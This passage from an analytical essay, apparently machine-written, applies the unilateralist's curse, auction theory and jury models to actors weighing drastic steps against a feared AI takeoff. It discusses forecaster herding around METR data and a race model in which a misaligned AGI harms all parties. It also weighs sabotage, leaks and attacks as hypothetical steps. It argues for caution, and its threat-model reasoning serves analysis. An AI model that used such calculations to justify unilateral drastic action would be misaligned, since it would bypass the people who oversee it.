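Actors with an extreme forecast will act only if they also think the step is good, so how much the impatient minority matters depends on how harmful the step is. Suppose that 5% of actors are sure the window will close within six months, while the rest expect it to last ten years. For a step with a value of −1, the minority accounts for about 36% of the mistaken decisions to act at once. For a step with a value of −3, it accounts for about 82%. Patient actors take such a step at once only if they overestimate its value by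 more than 4.17, while impatient actors do so if they overestimate it by just over 3. The exact share depends on how common very large errors are, but the worse the step, the more likely it is that the person who takes it believes there is no time left.

The calculation assumes that an actor's forecast is unrelated to its opinion of the step, but the two are probably correlated. Someone who thinks a dangerous takeoff is months away will often think stopping it would do enormous good. A mistaken forecast can therefore both raise the actor's estimate of G and lower its estimate of s. People who make such forecasts may also be overrepresented among those able to act, because they have more reason to acquire the means.

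The shortest forecast may still be right, in which case the person who holds it may be the only one to act in time. But if honest forecasts scatter around the truth, the shortest is more likely to be too short than too long, just as the highest bid in an auction is likely to be too high. Someone who notices that nearly all informed people expect more time should treat that as evidence about both the window and the step.

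### The fear of coming second

Scholars of war have studied a similar effect. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement could leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that power shifts over time. A rising state may promise to be generous once it is stronger, but nothing will then force it to keep the promise, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

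An invented example shows how this can happen without any miscalculation. Two states dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, so war now is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival. By next year its chance will have fallen to 40%. The rising state could then expect 50 from war, so it would never concede more than the other 50. The declining state attacks today because war now is worth 60 to it and waiting would get it at most 50. Both states would have preferred to war a lasting division that gave the declining state 65 and the rising state 35, but the rising state could not commit to keeping it.

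A state that starts a preventive war, like an actor that believes in a deadline, acts early because it expects its position to get worse. But the declining state in the example has made no mistake, so only a guarantee would stop it, as in a race. In practice, a government may also misjudge how fast its rival is rising, and then better information might be enough to stop it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the theory of investment under uncertainty to two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people do. The winner takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is misaligned, both rivals suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side and I the cost of deploying. The two payoffs are then

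leader: π × prize − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the rival prefers. Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, and the payoffs are 100 for the prize, −1,000 for a catastrophe and −10 for deploying. Leading is then worth −460 and following −500. Each rival expects deployment to do more harm than good but still prefers to deploy first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the difference would still be 40.

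Waiting normally protects an investor from a bad investment, but it doesn't protect the follower in Tan's model, because its rival deploys anyway and the follower suffers any catastrophe without a share of the prize. Nothing the rivals might learn about the size of the catastrophe would change what they do, so learning has no value to them. Tan concludes that even a limited AI disaster that convinced everyone the danger was greater than they had thought would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

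The argument depends on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy a system as dangerous as one's own. If the rival might also hold back, waiting could reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and the two terms would no longer cancel. Tan recognises part of this, writing that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing costs and benefits. In terms of the threshold, such monitoring would raise s. But he warns that monitoring could also set off a sprint if it revealed that the rival had almost finished.

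Tan then considers a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. To that developer, moving first seems to protect everyone, so its incentive to deploy grows by D multiplied by the difference in safety. If D is 1,000, believing that its system is only five percentage points safer adds 50, as much as the expected prize. The developers most afraid of catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan connects this with the unilateralist's curse. The comparison is fair because two rivals can each sincerely believe that they are the safer one, though at most one is right.

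The model has two players, who differ only in how safe they believe themselves to be. Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves it to later research to estimate the value of the option to wait. He therefore explains why that option becomes worthless when a rival is certain to move, but not how much it would be worth if the rival were only likely to move.

### When the deadline is real, uncertain or false

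Waiting can be irreversible, just as a drastic step can. People who argue for patience often cite the irreversibility of acting, but it has to be weighed against the irreversibility of waiting. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. The threshold formula allows for this by counting the harm from good steps that come too late against waiting.

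This reasoning becomes dangerous when an actor believes that humanity's survival is at stake. If the gain G is 100 times the loss L, and the window has an even chance of staying open, the threshold drops to 2%. An actor could then justify almost anything. The arithmetic is correct, but there are reasons to doubt the inputs. The value of c must reflect confidence that the step would prevent the disaster, and most acts of sabotage or disclosure probably would not. The loss could also be vast, because an attack might start a war and a leak might help a more reckless developer. Most importantly, an actor who sets G that high is usually relying on a private estimate, which the curse makes unreliable.

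Uncertainty about the forecast restores some of the value of waiting. Suppose an actor gives equal weight to an average window of one year and one of ten. Its s is the average of 61% and 95%, or 78%, so when the gain and the loss are equal it needs 82% confidence to act. An actor who is 75% confident in the step should then wait, although it would have acted if it had been sure of the shorter forecast. A small doubt will not make people who are nearly certain of an imminent takeoff much more patient. If an actor is 80% sure that the window will have closed in six months, and otherwise expects ten years, its threshold is 55%, compared with 50% if it had no doubt.

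A premature step can also ruin a later, better one. A company might use up its lead on a pause before it had safety research that needed the extra time. A dramatic warning that proved false might leave the public less willing to listen to the next. Such losses belong in L and can be large. If a bad step also destroyed a later opportunity worth as much as the original loss, L would double, and the actor who expects a year would need 84% confidence instead of 72%. However, according to the essay on option value, delay often reduces a step's benefits gradually, long before any window closes. Waiting is worthwhile only if the actor expects to make a better decision later or expects the step to become more beneficial.

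Past deadlines have also gone by without the expected disaster. Rotblat came to think that he had overestimated the danger of a German atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann argued for a first nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, but the Soviet arsenal grew and the two powers never fought a nuclear war. These cases offer limited reassurance, because the peace may have owed a good deal to luck, and no one would survive to record a deadline for human survival that proved real. Forecasts about AI have recently erred in the opposite direction, since experts have moved their expected dates closer.

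An actor can treat the passage of time as evidence against its own forecast. Take again the actor who gives equal weight to an average window of one year and one of ten. If a year passes and the window is still open, the weight on the shorter forecast should fall from 50% to 29%, and after two years to 14%. The confidence it needs to act should rise from 82% to 87% and then to 91%. An actor who began certain of the one-year forecast would make no such adjustment. If the window is equally likely to close in any month, that actor will expect it to last one more year on average, however many years have already passed.

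## What changes when the actors share a forecast

The analysis so far has assumed that the actors make mistakes independently, which is unrealistic for people who read the same forecasts and often know one another. Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make a vote or a consultation less able to correct it.

### Fewer outliers, worse votes

Suppose each actor's error has two parts. All the actors share one part, which might come from a report that everyone has read, and the other part is private to each of them. The letter r stands for the shared part's portion of the error's variance (its average squared size). It also equals the correlation between any two actors' errors. An actor's error is then

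√r × shared error + √(1 − r) × private error

where both errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the typical total error at 1, so a change in r makes no single actor more or less accurate. At r = 0 the errors are independent, and at r = 1 all the actors make the same mistake. The table gives illustrative results for five actors and a harmful step with V at −1.

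| Correlation r | Someone takes the step | A majority favours it | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 7% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 13% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1 |

Someone is less likely to act when the five actors' estimates are similar, because the highest estimate is then not far above the others. If their errors are identical, the five actors behave like one actor.

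Majority decisions also become less reliable when the actors share a forecast. A majority beats a single judge because one member's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate, but an error that everyone shares isn't offset. With independent errors, leaving the decision to a majority cuts the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 3%. When the correlation between errors (r) is 0.5, it cuts the chance from 41% to 11%, and when r is 1, it doesn't reduce the chance at all.

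A shared forecast also makes it more likely that no one takes a good step. With V at +1, the chance that all five actors wrongly hold back rises from almost nothing at r = 0 to about 1.5% at r = 0.5 and 16% at r = 1.

The last column of the table comes from the formula

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Averaging N independent estimates divides their variance by N. Averaging doesn't remove error that the estimates share, so the variance of a correlated group's average falls only to (1 + (N − 1)r)/N of a single estimate's variance, where r is the correlation between any two actors' errors. The group's effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would be just as accurate. At r = 0.5, five actors are as accurate as 1.7 independent judges, and adding more actors can't raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2.

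Voting has a similar limit when a shared cause can make voters more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve problems reliably, proves that even a committee of unlimited size is wrong as often as this happens. In the paper's illustration with r = 0.5, that is about 8% of the time.

The effective number describes how well a group's average judgment cancels out individual errors, and it understates the curse. Averaging the judgments of twenty actors at r = 0.5 reduces error only as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones, but there are still twenty private errors, any of which may be large. The chance that someone acts is 65%, compared with 97% for twenty independent actors and 28% for 1.9. A large group with a common outlook can therefore be too uniform to catch a mistake by pooling its judgments, yet still have enough outliers that one of them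 acts on it.

Kohli (2026) measured this loss of independence among AI models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

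Kohli's figure is a correlation between right and wrong answers, which is usually lower than the correlation between the underlying estimates. In the model above, a correlation of 0.5 between estimates produces a correlation of about 0.28 between votes, which makes five votes equivalent to 2.4 independent votes. Human forecasters may also be more varied than language models. Nobody has a comparable measurement for forecasts of takeoff.

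### When everyone leans the same way

A shared bias pushes every estimate in the same direction every time, whereas a group whose errors are only correlated is as likely to underrate a step as to overrate it, so its mistakes even out over many decisions. If all five actors overrate the harmful step by 1, it looks neutral to them on average, and each has an even chance of favouring it. Even if their private errors are independent, someone acts 97% of the time and the majority is wrong half the time.

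Adding voters helps only if their shared bias is smaller than the harm. If everyone overrates the step by 0.5, a majority of five is wrong 17% of the time and a majority of a very large group is almost never wrong. If everyone overrates it by 1.5, a majority of five is wrong 83% of the time and a majority of twenty-one 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority voting partly because it tends to reduce bias, but only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

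A shared belief in fast takeoff can have the same effect as an upward bias in actors' estimates of the step, even when those estimates are unbiased. In the earlier illustration of waiting, actors who expected the window to last ten years acted on estimates above 1.17, and those who expected it to last one year acted on estimates above 0.37. Lowering everyone's threshold by 0.80 leads to the same decisions as adding 0.80 to everyone's estimate.

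Expecting an imminent takeoff may also raise the actors' estimates of the step's value. Suppose five actors share the one-year forecast when the ten-year one is right, and it leads each of them to overrate the step by 1. The lower bar for acting would alone raise the chance that someone takes the harmful step at once from 7% to 36%, and the overrating would raise it further to 89%. A majority of these five would approve the step 24% of the time, whereas a majority of five patient and unbiased actors would almost never approve it.

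No one could distinguish a persistent bias from an unlucky shared error without a long series of similar decisions, and actors who expect an imminent takeoff will not have such a series.

### Whose forecasts people borrow

One early piece of evidence on how much AI forecasts depend on one another concerns deference, which here means adopting someone else's forecast because one trusts their judgment. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* urged people who lacked time to form their own view to say whose view they had adopted. It also invited readers to take a survey, which 91 users of two online forums answered in October 2022.

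The survey asked respondents whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed. The organisers also counted Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as a single cluster because they thought the three had closely related views.

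The respondents were volunteers and probably not typical, and it is hard to distinguish deferring from thinking for oneself. Someone who hears a technical reason why AI is ten years away may believe the reason persuaded them, when they really trusted the speaker. Many respondents may also have liked to think they had a view of their own. The survey therefore probably understates how much people deferred.

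Four years later, several of the same people were prominent in a new wave of alarm. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra as some of the most influential voices and calls the field a small world. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Cotra, who works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

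Many forecasters also use METR's data. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success. In April, the AI Futures Project called the trend in this measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her January predictions for AI's software engineering abilities felt much too conservative a month later. She also described the time horizon as the most useful way to make test results intuitive.

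Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that other famous charts of an approaching takeoff often use the same concept and data. Charts that seem to confirm each other may therefore rest on the same measurement. Naam argues that METR's tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark over the messier work people do in real jobs. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice than the charts imply. If he is right, everyone who relied on the charts has made the same error of overestimating the length of tasks AI can complete.

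METR's graph may also have become popular because outside evidence gave little support to short timelines. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* gives this explanation, citing interest rates, share prices and the long record of failed predictions. This is a guess about motives, and forecasters can reply that a direct measurement of AI is more relevant than an interest rate.

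Reliance on METR grew in November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary, so other forecasters had to trust METR's reading of data they could not see. METR takes no money from the AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there.

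### How the forecasts moved

Forecasters have not all moved together, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In early 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2028. By about the end of the year he did not expect even automated coding until late 2029. In April 2026 he moved that forecast to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their forecasts remained two years apart, but both had changed in response to largely the same METR data.

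The group's August update shows how hard it is to count independent pieces of evidence. The group estimated when automated coding would arrive using three methods, based on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. The dates were similar, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. For one important input, Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He replaced the faster estimate he drew from surveys of Anthropic's staff with their slower one, which made his forecast less extreme but also less independent.

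*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger revision in November. The whole group now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland saying that his median had previously been about 2030. The group said the biggest source of the change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR had said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If the true figure is near 1.3, every forecast that used the central estimate is too early for the same reason.

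The group inferred from METR's report an acceleration so large that even its fastest forecast, less than three months earlier, had given it a chance of under 4%. The old model may have been badly wrong, or the new estimate may be too high. Forecasters who all accept the report make the same choice between these explanations.

Broader panels disagree far more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. AI forecasters as a whole therefore do not share a single forecast.

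The correlation seems to be high within a circle of people who share data and friends, and much lower between that circle and everyone else. The separation is incomplete, though. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, later asked the panel's members to forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The curse depends on the correlation among those who might take a drastic step, many of whom may belong to the circle.

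Disagreement can also make a group look more independent than it is. The spread of forecasts reflects only the errors that differ between forecasters. A shared error shifts every forecast equally, so it can't be seen until the outcome is known. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Even with that much disagreement, the experts' forecasts could all have been too fast or all too slow.

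Recent results suggest that most forecasts of AI progress were too slow. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd includes himself among those who were too slow. Groups with very different methods and outlooks thus shared the error of underestimating progress, whereas critics of the alarmed circle fear overestimates.

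### Telling good evidence from herding

Agreement alone does not show herding, because people who follow the same good evidence will also agree. If METR's report is sound, forecasters were right to change their minds after reading it, and anyone who kept an old forecast to look independent made a mistake. Zvi thinks many who revised their forecasts in November were catching up with evidence that had been available for months, though he also worries that some overreacted.

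People who rely on the same report do not have independent evidence, however well they reason. If twenty of them reason correctly from a report that is wrong, all twenty will reach the wrong conclusion. Someone considering a drastic step should not count their agreement as twenty confirmations, whether they analyzed the report carefully or merely copied one another.

The reasons people revise their forecasts can help show whether they are following evidence or each other. People who follow evidence should revise when a new measurement appears and move back when a contrary one does, whereas people who follow each other tend to revise when a respected colleague does. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra attributed an earlier revision of her timelines more to thinking and talking with people than to "events in the world". The commenter found it a little suspicious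 that she had moved in the same direction as the general mood. This may be innocent, since conversation spreads good arguments as well as bad ones, and she made the revision before the largest shift in mood, which followed ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later as well as earlier, which is some evidence that it responds to more than the growing alarm around it.

A forecaster can also remove a shared source and see how far the conclusion changes. The November update allows a rough version of this test. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the acceleration they inferred from METR's report, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Both dates are early, so the case for a short timeline does not depend on METR alone, but the difference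 of more than a year matters a lot to someone deciding whether to wait. The two estimates may not be fully independent, because the surveys in the August update came from Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

Data from a different source provide a stronger test. In November OpenAI published research on its own progress, with richer data than METR's report contained. According to Mother Jones, the research found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. The results may differ because AI is speeding up work at one company more than at the other. But forecasters who gave great weight to METR's report should give comparable weight to OpenAI's research. If a group embraced the alarming result and ignored the reassuring one, its members would seem more likely to be following one another than the evidence.

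When a group's errors are highly correlated, people outside the group are the most valuable to consult. Suppose twenty insiders judge a proposed action and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Their combined judgment is as accurate as that of 1.23 independent judges, and adding eighty more insiders would raise that number only to 1.25. Adding one equally accurate outsider to the original twenty would raise it to 2.2 if the outsider's error were independent of theirs. An outsider with an independent error that was typically twice as large would still raise it to about 1.5.

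These illustrative figures assume that the group gives the outsider suitable weight, which is about 45% if the outsider is as accurate as an insider. With only one vote in 21, the outsider would have little effect. The 45% weight would also cut a bias that only the insiders shared from 1 to about 0.55.

Real outsiders are rarely so independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. Adding a judge from a different family helped more than adding one from the same family, but all 21 together were only as informative as about 2.6 independent judges. Human outsiders may likewise have read the same newspapers and seen the same charts. Discussion can make them even less independent, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes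 that social influence can amplify correlated errors. An outsider's opinion is therefore most useful when given before the group has explained its own.

Independent forecasts are not necessarily accurate either. According to Todd's evidence, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months even more than AI experts did, so an actor who turned to them out of worry about herding would have been further from the truth. Outsiders are useful because they make different mistakes. The actor therefore has reason to find out why they disagree, but not to adopt their dates outright.

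AI systems may soon seem like an easy source of outside opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Someone considering a drastic step needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if they take it, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even if they improve, thousands of actors who consult the same few models will not be getting independent opinions, and any mistake in those models will affect all of them at once.

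## How an actor can correct for the curse alone

An actor that cannot consult anyone can still correct for the curse. Before taking a drastic step, it should ask what the step would be worth if everyone else able to take it had declined. Its decision matters only in that case, because otherwise someone else will take the step anyway. If the others have all declined, they probably judged the step to be harmful, and their judgment may be as good as the actor's own.

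Bostrom and colleagues explain that a rational bidder avoids the winner's curse by offering only what it would expect the item to be worth if it won. Economists call this adjustment bid shading. An actor in a unilateralist situation can likewise assume that its own estimate is the highest when it values the step. An actor able to spoil an initiative should assume that its estimate is the lowest.

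### How high to set the bar

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires. They suppose that the values of possible steps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the actors' errors do the same. All the actors use the same minimum estimate, T, and act only on estimates above it. The best T makes this average as large as possible:

E[V × (1 − F(T − V)^N)]

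F(T − V) is the chance that one actor's estimate falls below T, so the part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of the N actors goes ahead. The best minimum, T, is 0 for a single actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

If one of four actors estimates a step's value at 0.9, it should therefore hold back. Since most steps have values near zero, a high estimate is probably partly due to luck, and an actor deciding alone would expect the true value to be half its estimate, or 0.45. When the actor also assumes that the other three estimates were all below the minimum, the value it expects drops below zero.

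The next table adds a minimum for twenty actors, calculated in the same way. The percentages are examples for a harmful step with V = −1 and a good step with V = +1.

| Actors | Minimum estimate | Harmful step taken, uncorrected | Harmful step taken, corrected | Good step missed, uncorrected | Good step missed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% | 6% |
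| 20 | 1.84 | 97% | 4% | almost 0% | 1% |

The correction prevents most harmful steps but also some good ones. Bostrom and colleagues find, in their own comparison for five actors, that it does nearly as well as methods that require communication.

The correction also requires actors to know how many of them there are, how widely values and errors vary, that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually apply it, because human reasoning is limited and people seldom have a single number for the value of a real decision. A few careful actors also cannot protect the group. If ten of the twenty actors in the table ignore the correction, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is still about 83%.

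### Why careful actors end up randomising

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse, as people usually describe it, affects only actors who fail to reason in this way. It adapts a model from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), in which a jury can convict only unanimously. Any juror can prevent a conviction by voting to acquit, just as any actor in a unilateralist situation can take the step. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that the defendant is guilty. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence may then vote to convict anyway. *Convicting the Innocent* shows that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

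*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which jurors can avoid this problem, because communication or the possibility of a mistrial makes it reasonable for each to vote according to their own evidence. The post, however, deals with actors who cannot talk to each other. In its example, a group of scientists separately decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression of which it is that is wrong with probability p. They all want the same outcome, and any one of them can publish.

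Suppose they all follow their own impressions. A scientist who favours publication can make a difference only if the other N − 1 are against it. The scientist's favourable impression cancels one unfavourable impression and leaves N − 2 others, so the chance that publication is good is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(N − 2))

If impressions are 75% accurate, this chance is 25% with three scientists, 10% with four and less than one in a million with fifteen, so the scientist should keep quiet. Everyone following their own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, because a scientist could do better by changing only their own strategy.

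Always keeping quiet doesn't work either. If the others would be silent whatever they thought, a scientist can't infer anything about their impressions from their silence. A scientist who favours publication would then be 75% confident that it was good, and should publish if the bar is 50%. Universal silence is stable only when the bar is at least as high as the accuracy of a single impression.

Between these extremes, there is an equilibrium in which scientists who favour publication choose at random whether to publish. They must publish just often enough for the silence of the others to lower a favourable scientist's confidence exactly to the bar. If q is the bar and x is the chance that a scientist with a favourable impression publishes, then

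x = (A − 1) / (A(1 − p) − p), where A = [(1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp)]^(1/(N − 1))

With fifteen scientists, impressions that are 75% accurate and a bar of 50%, x is about 15%. As the group grows, each member publishes less often, but the group's risk of a mistake does not disappear. In a very large group, the post's formulas imply a 42% chance that someone publishes when publication is harmful, and a 19% chance that nobody publishes when it would be good.

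Those figures are much better than the near certainty of harm when actors follow their own impressions, but they are still poor. A single scientist deciding for everyone would be wrong 25% of the time, while fifteen careful ones are wrong about 30% of the time, averaged over good and bad cases. The post concludes that a majority vote would do far better.

Careful actors do much worse here than in the table of minimum estimates, mainly because each scientist has only a favourable or an unfavourable impression and so cannot tell strong evidence from weak. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, actors can require an exceptionally high estimate before acting, and errors of ordinary size rarely produce one. Private correction is therefore most useful to actors who can tell how strong their evidence is. Even a high estimate is less reliable if very large errors are more common than a bell curve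 implies.

Randomising has another weakness. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that the best rule identical actors can share without communicating is an equilibrium. But if the rule involves chance, one actor can change its odds of acting without making the expected result any worse. In our illustrative example, if one of the fifteen scientists publishes whenever their impression is favourable, harmful publication rises from 43% to 55%, but missed opportunities fall from 18% to 5%, so the average error is still 30%. If a second scientist does the same, the average rises to 33%, and if all fifteen do, it reaches 49%. The rule could easily break down this way, because each scientist can truthfully say that abandoning it alone does no harm.

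### How a deadline changes the equilibrium

The bar q in this model corresponds to the action threshold in the earlier calculation about waiting. The next table, also an illustration, applies that calculation's thresholds for an equal gain and loss to fifteen actors whose signals are 75% accurate.

| What all the actors expect | Bar | Favourable actor acts now | Harmful step taken now |
|---|---|---|---|
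| Ten-year window | 95% | never | 0% |
| One-year window | 72% | 2% | 8% |
| Window closes before they learn | 50% | 15% | 43% |

All these actors correct fully for the curse, yet those who believe they face a deadline still take many harmful steps. They accept the risk of a harmful step to avoid missing a good one, but if the deadline is false, the risk brings no benefit.

The correction can also be unnecessary when an actor needs little confidence to act. Suppose three actors have signals that are 60% accurate, and each needs only 10% confidence that a step is good because the possible loss is small. Even if the other two have declined, an actor with a favourable signal should go ahead, because the chance that the step is good is still 40%. This might justify a low-stakes, reversible step, but hardly an attack or the release of a powerful model.

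### Whether people reason this way

Experiments with jury-like decisions suggest that many people can discount their own evidence in the right direction. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli and colleagues had groups of three or six people vote on such a decision. When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. This is like an actor in a unilateralist situation favouring the step but holding back. The theory explained individual votes well but explained the groups' decisions less well.

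Later experiments broadly agree. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that the theory predicts fairly well how people vote. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Participants in a standard jury experiment know how reliable their information is, unlike an actor considering a drastic step. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld this information from participants and still found strategic voting. But their participants knew the voting rule, and no jury experiment can reproduce the pressure of believing that a catastrophe is months away.

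*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied bidding outside the laboratory, in American auctions of offshore drilling rights between 1954 and 1970. It compared oil companies' bids with what each site later turned out to be worth. On average, companies bid less than a site's expected value, and they bid less aggressively where there were more potential rivals. The data ruled out a model in which companies ignored what winning would reveal about their rivals' estimates.

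This suggests that Atlantic Richfield's disappointment was not typical of the industry. Even so, Hendricks and colleagues found that companies overestimated the value of sites with six or fewer potential bidders and bid too much for them. A company can allow correctly for its rivals and still overbid if its initial estimate is too high.

Laboratory bidders have done worse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits an experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which people made offers to a better-informed seller. In one version, ignoring the link between what others know and how they behave leads to overbidding, and the average bid was 3.78, compared with about 3.00 for fully rational bidders. In a second version, the same mistake leads to underbidding, and the average bid was 0.74 instead of about 1.00. In a third, the mistake makes no difference, and the average bid was 2.03,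 almost exactly the rational 2.00. General enthusiasm for winning would not explain this pattern, because it would have raised bids in all three versions.

Practice may explain some of the difference between the oil companies and the laboratory bidders. The companies bid for many sites, employed experts and could see how much oil they found. People considering a drastic step on AI will probably face the choice once, so they are more like the laboratory bidders.

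Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society often doesn't need individuals to correct for the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs often pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs are probably wrong, but a market society benefits from letting them try. In both cases, an institution limits the damage from one person's optimism.

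Armstrong thinks that individuals need to allow for the curse where such protection is missing. He gives three such areas: small risks of extreme harm, activities with weak regulation, and new technologies. He wrote that future AI belongs to all three. Extreme risks are also hard to judge from experience, so people rely on theoretical models and can reach very different estimates, which makes the curse worse. An actor can apply his argument by asking beforehand who could stop the action if it is a mistake. A regulator is free to disagree with a researcher who reports a danger, but nobody has that chance once an employee has published a model.

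### What silence reveals when time seems short

An actor who expects a takeoff soon will often not know how many others could take the same step. A company's staff list does not show who could copy a model, and governments conceal their capacity for sabotage. Suppose twenty actors each believe that there are only four of them, and so act if they estimate V to be at least 1. If V is actually −1, the chance that at least one of them acts is 37%, compared with 4% if they had used the correct minimum. If four actors wrongly believe that there are twenty, the chance that none of them takes a step with V at +1 is 41%, compared with 6% if they had known the correct number. These figures are only illustrative. A rough count is still useful, because the correct minimum rises much more slowly than the number of actors.

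The actor must also judge why the others have not acted. Some may lack access, and some may never have thought of the step. Their silence is stronger evidence against the step if more of them have examined it. Suppose an actor has a favourable signal that is 75% accurate, and fourteen others are silent, each of whom would have acted if they had considered the step and liked it. If each of the fourteen had an even chance of having considered it, the actor should be only about 3% confident that the step is good. If each had only a 10% chance, the actor should be 59% confident.

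The oil auctions show how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. According to Hendricks and colleagues, companies employed scouts who could see which rivals were surveying an area, but not which sites those rivals had rejected. Companies even surveyed sites they had already rejected to hide where they planned to bid. Little interest in a site was also a bad sign, because companies tended to drop sites that looked poor after a first survey. Similarly, some people who seem never to have considered a drastic step may have briefly considered and dismissed it, or decided not to acquire the means.

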